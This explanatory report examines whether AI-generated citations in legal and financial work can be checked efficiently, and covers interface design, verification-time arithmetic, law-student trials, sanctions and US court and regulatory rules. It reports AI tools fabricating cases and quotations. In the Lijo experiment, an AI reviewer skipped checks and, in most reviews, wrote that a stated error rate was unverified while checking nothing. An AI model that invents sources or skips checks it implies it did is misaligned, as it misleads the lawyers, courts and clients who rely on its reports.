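Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This fits the results from Kim and colleagues and from Irons and colleagues. But sources only save effort when they take the reader close to the evidence. A link to the first page of a 60-page opinion saves far less work than a link to the right paragraph.

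### Designs that make checking easier

The best-supported improvement is to show the source passage next to the claim. Irons and colleagues found that doing this saved time without a significant loss of accuracy. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed also preferred excerpts tied to specific claims over plain links. Analysts in the FinGround pilot had a similar preference for citations to table cells. These preferences don't show that people catch more errors, though, and no experiment described here tested whether people use passages more than ordinary links.

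Existing chatbots could adopt this design fairly easily. Ouyang and Narechania found that all nine systems they examined in July 2025 put references in the text, and seven showed a preview when users hovered over them. The students in their study hovered more often than they clicked, so putting the supporting sentence in the preview, instead of only a title and address, would probably reach more people.

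For legal work, the preview should include enough surrounding text to show who is speaking and what the court decided. For financial work, it should include the column heading and the unit, as Nandula also suggests. Each preview should link to its place in the full document. Irons and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of evidence together but did not test a combined design.

Tools should also keep the evidence separate from any AI verdict. Irons and colleagues connect their results to older research on automation, which found that software that finds information tends to help people, while software that recommends a decision makes them less likely to notice its errors. A tool that only displays a passage leaves the judgment to the lawyer, who may skip the reading if the tool adds "this case supports your argument." According to earlier work that Irons and colleagues cite, explanations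 that give the case for and against a claim may reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

Confidence scores are harder to recommend. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 77% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a legal matter, and 72% said the same for financial planning. But interviewees disagreed about what a score meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already checked. Li and Aral found that highlighting the AI's confidence lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low, so it did not help people tell good answers from bad ones.

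According to Blanchard and colleagues, general warnings that AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes an interface that pairs claims with evidence, reviews earlier studies and is slightly more positive about simple warnings that stay on screen. It also reports that highlighting uncertain words can reduce overreliance but often slows users down and does not reliably improve their decisions overall. More specific warnings seem more promising. For example, a legal tool could display a warning that it has not checked whether a case is still good law, so users know to check this themselves.

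### Evidence from lawyers and analysts

None of the six experiments in the table set out to recruit lawyers or financial professionals. The large US samples presumably included some, but the main results are for the general public. The 18 studies listed by Blanchard and colleagues include work with medical students and management consultants, but none is set in legal practice or financial analysis.

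Most research on legal and financial professionals does not address whether citations help people rely on AI answers more wisely. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) includes a survey of 380 law students in India. Those who had encountered fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often. This suggests that some people start checking only after they encounter a fabrication. However, the students reported their own behavior, and those who check more are also more likely to find fabrications.

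Williams mentions a study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers to answers from other law professors. That judgment of quality doesn't show whether they would have noticed a false citation. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025), a study of how to build a tool for finding precedents in Chinese law, notes that researchers who study how people use computers have paid little attention to legal practitioners.

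Interviews give some idea of how lawyers check AI answers. One public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* asked ChatGPT for a provision of the Washington State code. ChatGPT was wrong at first, but the defender found the answer fairly quickly by "babysitting it". The defender knew enough to recognize the mistake, but someone without legal training might have missed it.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examines how AI affects financial analysts' reports. The researchers could see when a report cited FactSet, a financial data company with its own AI tool, but not what analysts had typed or clicked. A citation in a finished report doesn't show whether the analyst opened the source and compared the numbers.

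Professionals could do better than the participants in these experiments because they know the subject and have more to lose, or worse because their sources are longer, their deadlines are tighter, and a real case with a plausible holding looks more authoritative than a link about Brazil's population. An experiment could test this by giving lawyers a draft brief with some planted misstatements of real cases, and randomly assigning them ordinary links, supporting passages or AI explanations. A similar experiment could give analysts a draft report containing figures from the wrong year. Both should record which sources people opened, how many errors they caught, and how many correct statements they rejected.

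## Does AI still save time once every citation is checked?

AI can still save time when every citation is checked, but only if each check is short. For a brief that has 30 citations and takes six hours by hand, checks averaging 10 minutes each could erase the saving. Law students in randomized trials have usually worked faster with AI, but most of those trials stopped timing when the students handed in their work, with any errors still in it. The clearest saving after checking comes from a task in which software showed the exact quotation behind each claim.

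### The break-even point

AI saves time if:

time by hand > time to draft with AI + (number of citations × time per check)

Suppose a brief with 30 citations takes six hours by hand and one hour with AI, before checking. AI then saves time only if checking averages less than 10 minutes per citation. At five minutes each, the whole job takes three and a half hours. At 15 minutes each, it takes eight and a half hours, which is longer than writing the brief by hand.

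The 10-minute break-even point is an average, and a few hard citations can take up most of the checking time. If 25 checks take four minutes each and the other five take 40, the total is 300 minutes, or 10 per citation. If the AI draft has 60 citations instead of 30, the break-even point falls to five minutes per citation.

This calculation leaves out some of the time each method takes. Hand research also needs checking, since people mistype page numbers and misremember holdings. If a final check of the hand-written brief takes three minutes per citation, the total time by hand is seven and a half hours, and the break-even point rises to 13 minutes. With AI, the lawyer also has to replace any false citations. If 2% are false and each takes an hour to replace, that adds an average of 36 minutes and lowers the break-even point to just under 12 minutes.

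If, as Williams argues, the only way to find a case the AI omitted is to redo the research, a lawyer who insists on finding every omission will save little or no time. AI is therefore most likely to save time for a lawyer who already knows the leading cases.

### Why spot checks fall short

A lawyer in a hurry may check only some of the citations. Suppose each of the 30 has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that the brief has at least one false citation is:

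1 − 0.98^30 = 45%

If the lawyer checks 10 at random and fixes any errors, 20 unchecked citations remain:

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

The lawyer has done a third of the work, but the brief still has a one-in-three chance of containing a false citation. The table assumes that each check takes five minutes and never misses an error.

| Citations checked | Time saved compared with six hours by hand | Chance that a false citation remains |
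|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 45% |
| 10 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 33% |
| 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 18% |
| 28 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 4% |
| 30 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 0% |

The lawyer has to check 28 of the 30 citations to get the risk below 5%, and checking the last two takes only another 10 minutes.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) suggests evaluating skipped checks by dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors that get through. Here, skipping a check saves five minutes and lets through an average of 0.02 false citations, so it saves 5 / 0.02 = 250 minutes per false citation. Skipping saves time overall only if a false citation takes less than about four hours to deal with on average, including those nobody notices. A lawyer who has to answer a judge's order, correct the brief and explain the mistake to the client could easily spend longer than that, even without a fine.

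Choosing which citations to check works better than sampling at random, because errors are more likely in some places than others. But a court can sanction a lawyer for a false citation even on a minor point. Williams writes that when verification is costly, a New York lawyer can decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts that are easy to verify, check everything, or check only part of the output. A lawyer who checks only part of it accepts the remaining risk and still has to certify the filing.

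### Yuvaraj's paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that checking often leaves AI with negligible net value. AI models can't assess whether a statement is true, and users can't see how a model arrived at it. Lawyers have strict duties to be honest and not to mislead the court, so they must check whatever the model produces. Greater efficiency therefore brings a "correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify". Austin (2026), in a blog post of the same title about the article, reproduces the argument as a formula in which net value equals efficiency gains minus verification costs.

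The formula is right, but the two terms don't necessarily cancel out. In the brief above, checking time depends on the number of citations and the minutes per check. If a faster model drafts the brief in 10 minutes instead of an hour, the checks take as long as before and the lawyer saves another 50 minutes. Checking time would rise along with the time saved only if faster drafting led to more citations or to errors that took longer to find. In the commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj gives a different reason: mistakes harm clients more as people trust AI more. That is a reason to check carefully, but it doesn't show how long the checks take. Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis.

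Checking limits how much time AI can save. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all would work at most 404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement said models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure left out the review. GDPval estimates that experts who review GPT-5's drafts and redo the ones that fail would work only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. A newer model should fail less often, but review time would still limit the speedup unless the review also got faster.

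### Replies to Yuvaraj

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critical response in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, argues that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so AI moves the work of checking rather than creating it. It also points out that Yuvaraj has no data showing that a case found by AI takes longer to check than one found any other way. This is the best objection, because whether AI saves time depends on how much checking it adds, but the response has no timings for citation checks either.

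A lawyer with more than three decades in practice replied in the comments that no data are needed. An invented case can take a long time to check because the lawyer keeps looking for something that doesn't exist, a problem textbooks rarely cause. That is true when searching by hand, but software can find nearly all invented cases, which leaves the slower job of reading the real ones.

Slaw also says that Yuvaraj relies on dated studies and ignores newer tools that search legal databases and validate citations. Such tools do make checks faster. In the example, a link to the right paragraph could cut each check from 15 minutes to three, which would turn a loss of time into a saving of three and a half hours. Someone would still need to read the passage, though.

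The other reply is that much legal work has no citations. Slaw criticizes Yuvaraj for giving transactional and in-house lawyers only one paragraph in a 28-page paper. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where it says verification is light, from core legal work, where it says verification is heavy. A lawyer who asks AI to shorten an email to a client can check the result by reading it once. A contract summary contains no case citations, but someone still has to compare it with the contract.

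### Trials with law students

A trial that measures time only until people hand in their work can count a skipped check as time saved. In an example from Lijo, two analysts each use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. The second analyst looks faster, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

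*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomized trial of AI in legal analysis, gave some law students GPT-4 and found large, consistent gains in speed but only slight, uneven gains in quality.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tool. Vincent AI, from the legal technology company vLex, searches legal sources before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, worked through a problem before answering. In the study, 127 law students did six assignments, some with one of these tools and some without AI. Two law firms and two law schools paid for the study, and the AI companies provided free access.

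LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the detailed results from the working paper:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Less time, in five of six assignments | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Higher quality, in four of six assignments | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 3 | 11 |

Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, according to the abstract of the 2025 working paper. Quality improved mostly because the writing was clearer, better organized and more professional. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed.

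The published article also reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%, but these are not the same as time savings. A student who became 130% more productive through speed alone would need less than half the original time, but the largest time reduction in the working paper was 37%. The productivity measure presumably also reflects better work.

The trial shows that students with a retrieval tool can work faster without handing in more hallucinations. It doesn't show how much time they would have saved after checking every citation. The o1-preview group needed to check more, since 11 hallucinations remained in its work, or 11 in about 250 assignments if the assignments were divided evenly. Finding them might have taken only a little more time, or enough to cancel the time saved.

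Schwarcz, who worked on both trials, partly agrees with Yuvaraj about earlier tools. He writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work was often slower than doing the work directly, or gave worse results, especially for highly skilled lawyers. He thinks newer evidence is turning in AI's favor.

### When the sources are close at hand

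Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota ran another trial, with about 100 law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo explaining a legal rule from five supplied sources, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the AI group's memos were 50% to 70% better and took less time. Any citation to the five sources would have been fairly easy to check because the students already had them.

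In the last task, everyone had 20 minutes to revise a second memo with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines or when they are tired, though lawyers may be most tempted to use it then.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that best shows whether AI still saves time after checking. It studied debt cases in which the defendant never responded, so it had little to do with case law. Before a Los Angeles court rules for the debt buyer, court staff have to confirm more than a dozen requirements, such as the date of the last payment, in files that average about 55 pages.

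The researchers built an assistant with GPT-4.1 that first extracts quotations and tables from the file. Software then searches the original file for each one and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation from what is left, and the user sees the quotation next to the recommendation, with a link to the highlighted page.

The 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Those with it were 25.9% faster, saving about 13 of the roughly 49 seconds each requirement otherwise took. They were also more accurate, by 5.3 percentage points. They accepted some wrong recommendations that people without AI would have avoided, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

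The savings depended on how much searching the assistant replaced. Students saved 34% of their time on finding the last payment date and 30% on finding the balance owed, tasks that can require looking through many pages for one fact. They saved only 7% on checking whether the file contained evidence that the debtor had agreed to the debt, because they knew where to look. They saved 18% on tracing the chain of companies that had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. The 7% and 18% savings were not statistically significant.

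Worledge and colleagues suggest using AI where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. This suits a date shown beside the sentence that states it better than a court's holding, since the reader may need to read several pages to decide whether a quotation is fair. They also describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut the time needed to review legal complaints by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time.

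### Accounting, consulting and investment research

The evidence is thinner outside law. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) predicts that requiring accountants to verify AI answers will take more of their time than letting them use AI freely, although quicker access to evidence could offset the extra time. The paper does not test this. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) compares AI agents with estimates of how long auditors need for the same documents, but the estimates exclude review by senior staff and any rework that follows. The FinGround pilot can't settle the question either, because it had no control group.

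An experiment with management consultants, which Lijo reanalyzes, shows why time savings alone can be misleading. The researchers deliberately chose a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about 25 more wrong answers per 100 consultants. By Lijo's measure, AI was worth using only if someone could find and fix a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

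Lijo also tested an AI model as a reviewer of financial figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each with nine figures from companies' quarterly reports, and could look up the figures one at a time. Lijo had put an error in 30% of the drafts. When he told the model the true error rate, it caught every error. When he said the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. The model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the misses came from skipped lookups. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

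These results come from one AI model acting on costs stated in its instructions, so they may not apply to people. But they illustrate how a reputation for accuracy can lead a reviewer to skip checks before anyone has shown that the reputation is deserved.

Another part of the experiment supports Yuvaraj. Lijo had the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 draft 20 briefs and Sonnet check every line. Sonnet found nothing to correct, so the check provided only reassurance, and the process took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

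### Who files false citations

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, examines the lawyers behind 114 US cases in Charlotin's database from June 2023 to early October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one with four cases in 30 days.

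These shares don't prove that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn says small and solo practices dominate the US legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, although Sullivan & Cromwell's review did not catch the firm's own. Still, a solo lawyer has no colleague to do a second check and may have less access to the databases that make checks quick.

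Slaw blames false citations on lawyers who use general chatbots for legal research. That explains many of the cases but not all, since some involved AI tools from Westlaw or Lexis.

The break-even calculation is different for people without a lawyer, who account for most of the US cases in the database. Someone who couldn't write a brief in six hours, or at all, gains far more from an AI draft than a lawyer does. But each check takes longer without legal training or a paid database. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyzed 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems. A minority compared answers from several models or asked other users before acting. Most accounts mentioned no checking, though some of those people may have checked without saying so.

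### Why lawyers say they did not check

404 Media collected lawyers' explanations from court records across the US for *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. The lawyers most often blamed an assistant. A Florida lawyer who had taken an appeal for free hired a paralegal to draft the brief, then read and filed it without looking at the cases. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file had a paralegal write the draft and said there was no time to review it carefully.

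Others blamed an emergency. Lawyers in Michigan were preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when their internet connection failed, and they missed incorrect text that AI had added after five case citations. A New York lawyer had recently lost her husband. Several said they hadn't known that AI could invent cases. A lawyer in Louisiana said she had checked the citations, but with an AI-assisted Westlaw product instead of the ordinary database.

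These lawyers were trying to avoid or reduce a punishment, so they had reason to choose the most sympathetic explanation. Even so, the stories about assistants suggest a flaw in the break-even sum, which counts drafting and checking as one person's time. Often one person saves time by using AI and another has to do the checking. The second person may not know that AI was used, and each can assume that the other has read the cases.

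A Texas lawyer whose law clerk had used AI now requires staff to give him a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked. This should shorten his own check, because the person who chose the case has to find the passage. It also makes an invented case easy to spot, since there is nothing to print.

### What public defenders say

Public defenders have a strong reason to want to work faster. Some in Louisiana have had as many as 1,000 clients, which leaves a few hours for each. A two-and-a-half-hour citation check could use up most of that time.

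All 17 public defense professionals interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* said a person must verify AI output. One wanted a rule requiring this, because people short of time would be tempted to accept the output unchecked. Some said misleading summaries were harder to spot than fake citations. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites 2025 interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research, so few would probably let software do the checking.

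The defenders saw more promise in using AI to review evidence than to do legal research, which many described as a small part of their job. One case can come with 12 hours of video, most of it irrelevant. An AI transcript lets a defender search for a word and listen to the original recording at that point. One interviewee said that knowing where to fast-forward had "just saved [us] two hours". Checking a passage this way takes seconds, but it won't reveal anything important the transcript left out. Several defenders said they would still watch the recordings themselves.

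## What do courts and financial regulators require?

Courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for its citations, and several US states have adopted or proposed rules that explicitly require verifying them. US financial regulators apply their existing rules to AI and have mostly added suggestions, which place more emphasis than the court rules on keeping a record of what the AI produced.

### The duty to verify

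In 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. As Williams explains, the opinion advises lawyers to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only in the versions that states adopt, and it does not apply to people representing themselves.

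Opinion 512 lets a lawyer check less when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on" a tool's results. For citations, that would take a lot of testing. Suppose a lawyer tries a tool on 30 citations and finds no errors. A tool with a 9.5% error rate would still pass that test one time in 20:

0.905^30 = 5%

To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with the same confidence, the lawyer would need about 300 correct citations in a row. Even at a 1% error rate, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing a false one. The test results also go out of date, because a tool's performance can change while its name stays the same. The permission to check less is therefore more useful for an internal summary than for the citations in a brief.

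New York's court system adopted Part 161 of its rules in March 2026, effective June 1. It covers lawyers and self-represented litigants, and contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. If a judge has adopted the model rule, anyone who uses AI must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, "carefully review" the filing and "independently ensure" that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". An older rule on signatures still binds every lawyer and party appearing before judges who have not adopted the model rule.

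Under the model rule, a signature certifies that the review took place, not that the tool was reliable or that using it was sensible. Williams reads the signature as accepting personal responsibility for whatever the tool produced. The wording is still demanding, because a lawyer who carefully reviews a brief but misses an invented case has met the duty to "carefully review" but arguably not the duty to "independently ensure".

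Other states are moving in the same direction. The Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 (case number SC2026-0673), according to UNC Law Library. Demir wrote in October 2026 that California and Texas had proposals pending.

| Rule | Status | Who must verify | What they must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Part 161 | In effect; judges choose whether to adopt the model rule | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | The filing has no fabricated or fictitious material |
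| Florida, SC2026-0673 | Adopted | Those who file in state courts | Authorities exist and are "accurately cited" |
| California State Bar | Proposed, as of October 2026 | Lawyers | Authorities exist and are accurate |
| Texas | Proposed, as of October 2026 | Anyone who signs a filing | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |

Texas's proposal is the clearest about misrepresented sources because it mentions holdings. A lawyer in Florida could argue that a real case with the right name and page number is "accurately cited" even if the case does not support the claim. That argument would probably fail, since lawyers already have a general duty not to mislead a court. But a self-represented litigant reading the rule might honestly think looking up the case was enough.

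Courts have also set rules for themselves. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. New York's policy for judges and court staff treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing. In a survey of 112 federal judges that Williams cites, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work and 30% had used AI for legal research. Charlotin's database of false citations includes some judges' own orders.

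### Federal appeals courts and *Ayinde*

At least five federal appeals courts addressed the problem in 2026. The Fifth Circuit sanctioned the lawyer in *Fletcher*, the Sixth removed the lawyer in *Farris* from the appeal and refused to pay him, and the Ninth suspended lawyers for six months. In *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms*, the Seventh Circuit dealt with a fake quotation attributed to a real case. The Tenth wrote a new rule requiring a person to review AI-assisted filings. The penalties vary widely, partly because courts consider how candid a lawyer was after the errors came to light.

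In England's leading judgment, *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court concluded that guidance on AI was not enough by itself. It expected managing partners and the heads of barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure lawyers followed it. The court heard two cases together. In one, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that the worst conduct could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

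*Ayinde* puts pressure on the people who can change how a firm works. That seems sensible, because often one person drafts a document and another signs it. In the Delaware fee dispute, by contrast, the judge fined the lawyer but did not penalize the firm.

### Do sanctions deter?

The evidence that sanctions deter careless citation is weak. Demir points out that the number of cases has kept growing despite fines and disciplinary referrals, and that 1,264 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database came from 2026. But AI use also grew, and judges became better at spotting false citations, so the total might have risen faster without sanctions. The recent slowdown could be due to sanctions or to better tools.

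Repeat offenders would be more direct evidence. Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample of 114 cases, but the one with four cases in 30 days may have filed several of the documents in those cases before any court had imposed a penalty.

A rough calculation suggests that fines alone give lawyers little reason to check. Take the earlier example of a brief with 30 citations, each with a 2% chance of being false. Skipping the checks saves two and a half hours, worth $750 at an assumed $300 an hour, and leaves a 45% chance that the brief contains a false citation. Assume that a court notices the problem in a quarter of such briefs. In Vaquill's US data, about 27% of the entries for lawyers involved a fine or fee award, with a median of $3,000. The expected fine is then:

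0.45 × 0.25 × 0.27 × $3,000 = $91

The typical fine would have to be about $25,000 to match the $750 saved. This calculation leaves out suspensions, lost clients and news stories, any of which could cost far more than the fine. It also assumes that lawyers weigh the odds, but some lawyers punished by courts said they hadn't known that AI could invent cases. A penalty can't deter someone who doesn't know about the risk, although news of other people's penalties may warn them.

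Courts would probably achieve more by detecting more false citations than by raising fines. Lawyers who are caught also face every other consequence, including embarrassment, and software can already find nearly all invented cases. If courts looked up every citation at filing, they would rarely miss an invented case.

New York's model rule could provide better evidence, since some judges will adopt it and others will not. Researchers could compare how often false citations appear in filings submitted to each group of judges. They would have to check a random sample of filings instead of counting published decisions, because judges who adopt the rule may also look harder for errors.

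### Careful review without error rates

Williams examined New York's rules, judicial policies, bar association reports and training materials, and concluded that they call for lawyers to make judgments for which nobody has the evidence. To decide how much checking a tool needs, a lawyer would have to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies mainly measure the failure rate, for a few tools at one point in time.

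One course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable. A guide for legal aid programs tells them to define their own success metrics, including error rates. The state bar's committee on AI and emerging technologies questioned whether lawyers can supervise a tool they do not understand, but still told them to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security."

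Williams argues that institutions have replaced the missing evidence with procedures such as training, written policies and small private trials. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 case in a Mississippi federal court, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. Among other things, the court ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI. Williams attributes the failure to the policy, which required verification but didn't specify how much was needed for this tool and task.

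That explanation is not entirely convincing. A single lookup will expose a citation to a nonexistent case, whatever the tool's average error rate, so the more likely problem with such citations is that nobody looked them up. Williams accepts that citation checking is a defined task with adequate software to support it.

This is also the best argument for New York's approach. Lawyers need an error rate to decide which citations to leave unchecked, but not if they have to check every one. The rule also stays useful when the models change, whereas a published error rate may describe a product that no longer exists. And it makes the person who chose the citation responsible for checking it, which that person can usually do more easily than an opponent or a judge who has never seen the case.

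The criticism is much stronger for errors that a lookup can't find. A lawyer can check 30 references but can't read every decision the AI might have missed. A lawyer who knew that a tool often omits controlling state appellate decisions, for example, would know where to search again. Court administrators also need evidence about which errors a tool tends to make. When New York's court system approves an AI tool for its staff, it is confirming that the product is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for any particular legal task.

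Williams contrasts this with technology-assisted review, in which software picks out the documents that a party must hand over in a lawsuit. The collection is fixed, so people can label a random sample and estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. Courts have accepted the method for more than a decade. Williams thinks statistical methods don't apply in the same way to a generated brief, because each brief is unique and one false citation can be serious.

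This goes too far and is hard to reconcile with Williams's own call for error rates by task. A tool's average error rate can't prove that a particular brief is sound, but researchers can still collect hundreds of briefs and count the false citations, as Liu and colleagues did with ChatGPT's output. The hard part is paying experts to judge whether the real cases cited support the claims, and repeating the work whenever the tool changes.

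The current approach is harder on people who represent themselves. If their judge uses the model rule, they must certify the same review as a lawyer, without a lawyer's training. Many people may be in this position. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, software flagged AI-generated text in about 1% of those from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026. Such software makes mistakes, but probably not enough to explain the increase.

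### FINRA's suggestions for brokerage firms

FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms, says its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110, for example, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. A firm that uses AI carelessly can therefore breach these rules, even though FINRA has no rule about AI citations.

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, gives more specific advice, which it presents as steps firms "may want to consider". It suggests testing a tool's accuracy and reliability before using it, then monitoring its prompts and outputs. Monitoring may include storing logs of both, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people regularly check the output for errors.

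The advice is relevant to source grounding because the most common use of generative AI among FINRA's members is summarizing documents and extracting information from them. But a log of prompts and outputs does not show whether a figure came from the right column or whether anyone compared the answer with the filing.

FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on December 9, 2025 (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025), and its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. A quarter of member firms have now told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026).

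In its new report, FINRA pays particular attention to AI agents, warning that they can compound hallucinated errors and that their work can be hard to audit. Suppose an agent takes revenue from the wrong year, calculates a growth rate and uses it to value a company. A reviewer who sees only the valuation has to work back through every step to find the mistake. FINRA suggests logging agents' activity in detail, limiting their access to the firm's systems, establishing clear authority to shut them down and keeping them away from trading and payment systems.

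### A gap in the bank guidance

Federal bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk on April 17, 2026, but left out generative AI, the kind that writes cited answers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC published it as *Model Risk Management* (2026), or OCC Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2. The guidance replaces a 2011 version and covers statistical and economic models, such as those that estimate whether borrowers will repay. It also excludes agentic AI, and describes both kinds of AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

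The guidance is also not binding for the models it does cover, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also promised to publish a request for information (a formal call for comments) on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December.

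The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warned banks not to treat the exclusion as a relief, because examiners would still ask how they tested and monitored generative AI. That prediction has held up fairly well. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk levels for examiners to use.

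The OCC then partly filled the gap for national banks. Its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated November 4, announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for all the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, not only for systems that outperform people.

The OCC's framework (2026) bases the strength of a bank's controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This is reasonable, but a draft can later affect important decisions. If a loan officer copies an AI-generated debt figure from an internal memo into a credit decision, the figure deserves the same checking as the decision.

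Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that human review can mean approving an output before anyone uses it, or monitoring the system with the power to intervene. Approval beforehand is safer for a cited figure, because someone monitoring overall performance may never see that number. The OCC's framework also suggests that banks consider how they manage the data in prompts, outputs and logs. It creates no enforceable requirements and, according to the law firm, sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

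Auditors face firmer documentation duties under the PCAOB standard described earlier, which requires records that an experienced outsider could follow. This is also a good test for AI-assisted answers, even where no rule requires it.

### What a usable record contains

A usable record lets someone who was not involved repeat the check. The entries below are invented, apart from the OCC documents. The legal claim comes from a lawyer's memo to a bank, and the financial one uses the earlier gross margin example.

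| Field | Legal entry | Financial entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The April 2026 model risk guidance does not cover generative AI | Gross margin was 62.4% in 2025 |
| Source | OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | The company's 2025 annual report, income statement |
| Exact passage or cells | "not within the scope of this guidance", under "Highlights" | Revenue, 2025: 4,200. Cost of revenue, 2025: 1,580. Both in $ millions |
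| Calculation | None | (4,200 − 1,580) / 4,200 |
| Version and date | Issued April 17, 2026 | Original filing, February 2026 |
| Later changes | OCC examiner framework of November 4 does address generative AI; added to memo | No restatement found |
| Model version | Research assistant 5.2, web search on, December 1, 2026 | Research assistant 5.2, filings search on, December 1, 2026 |
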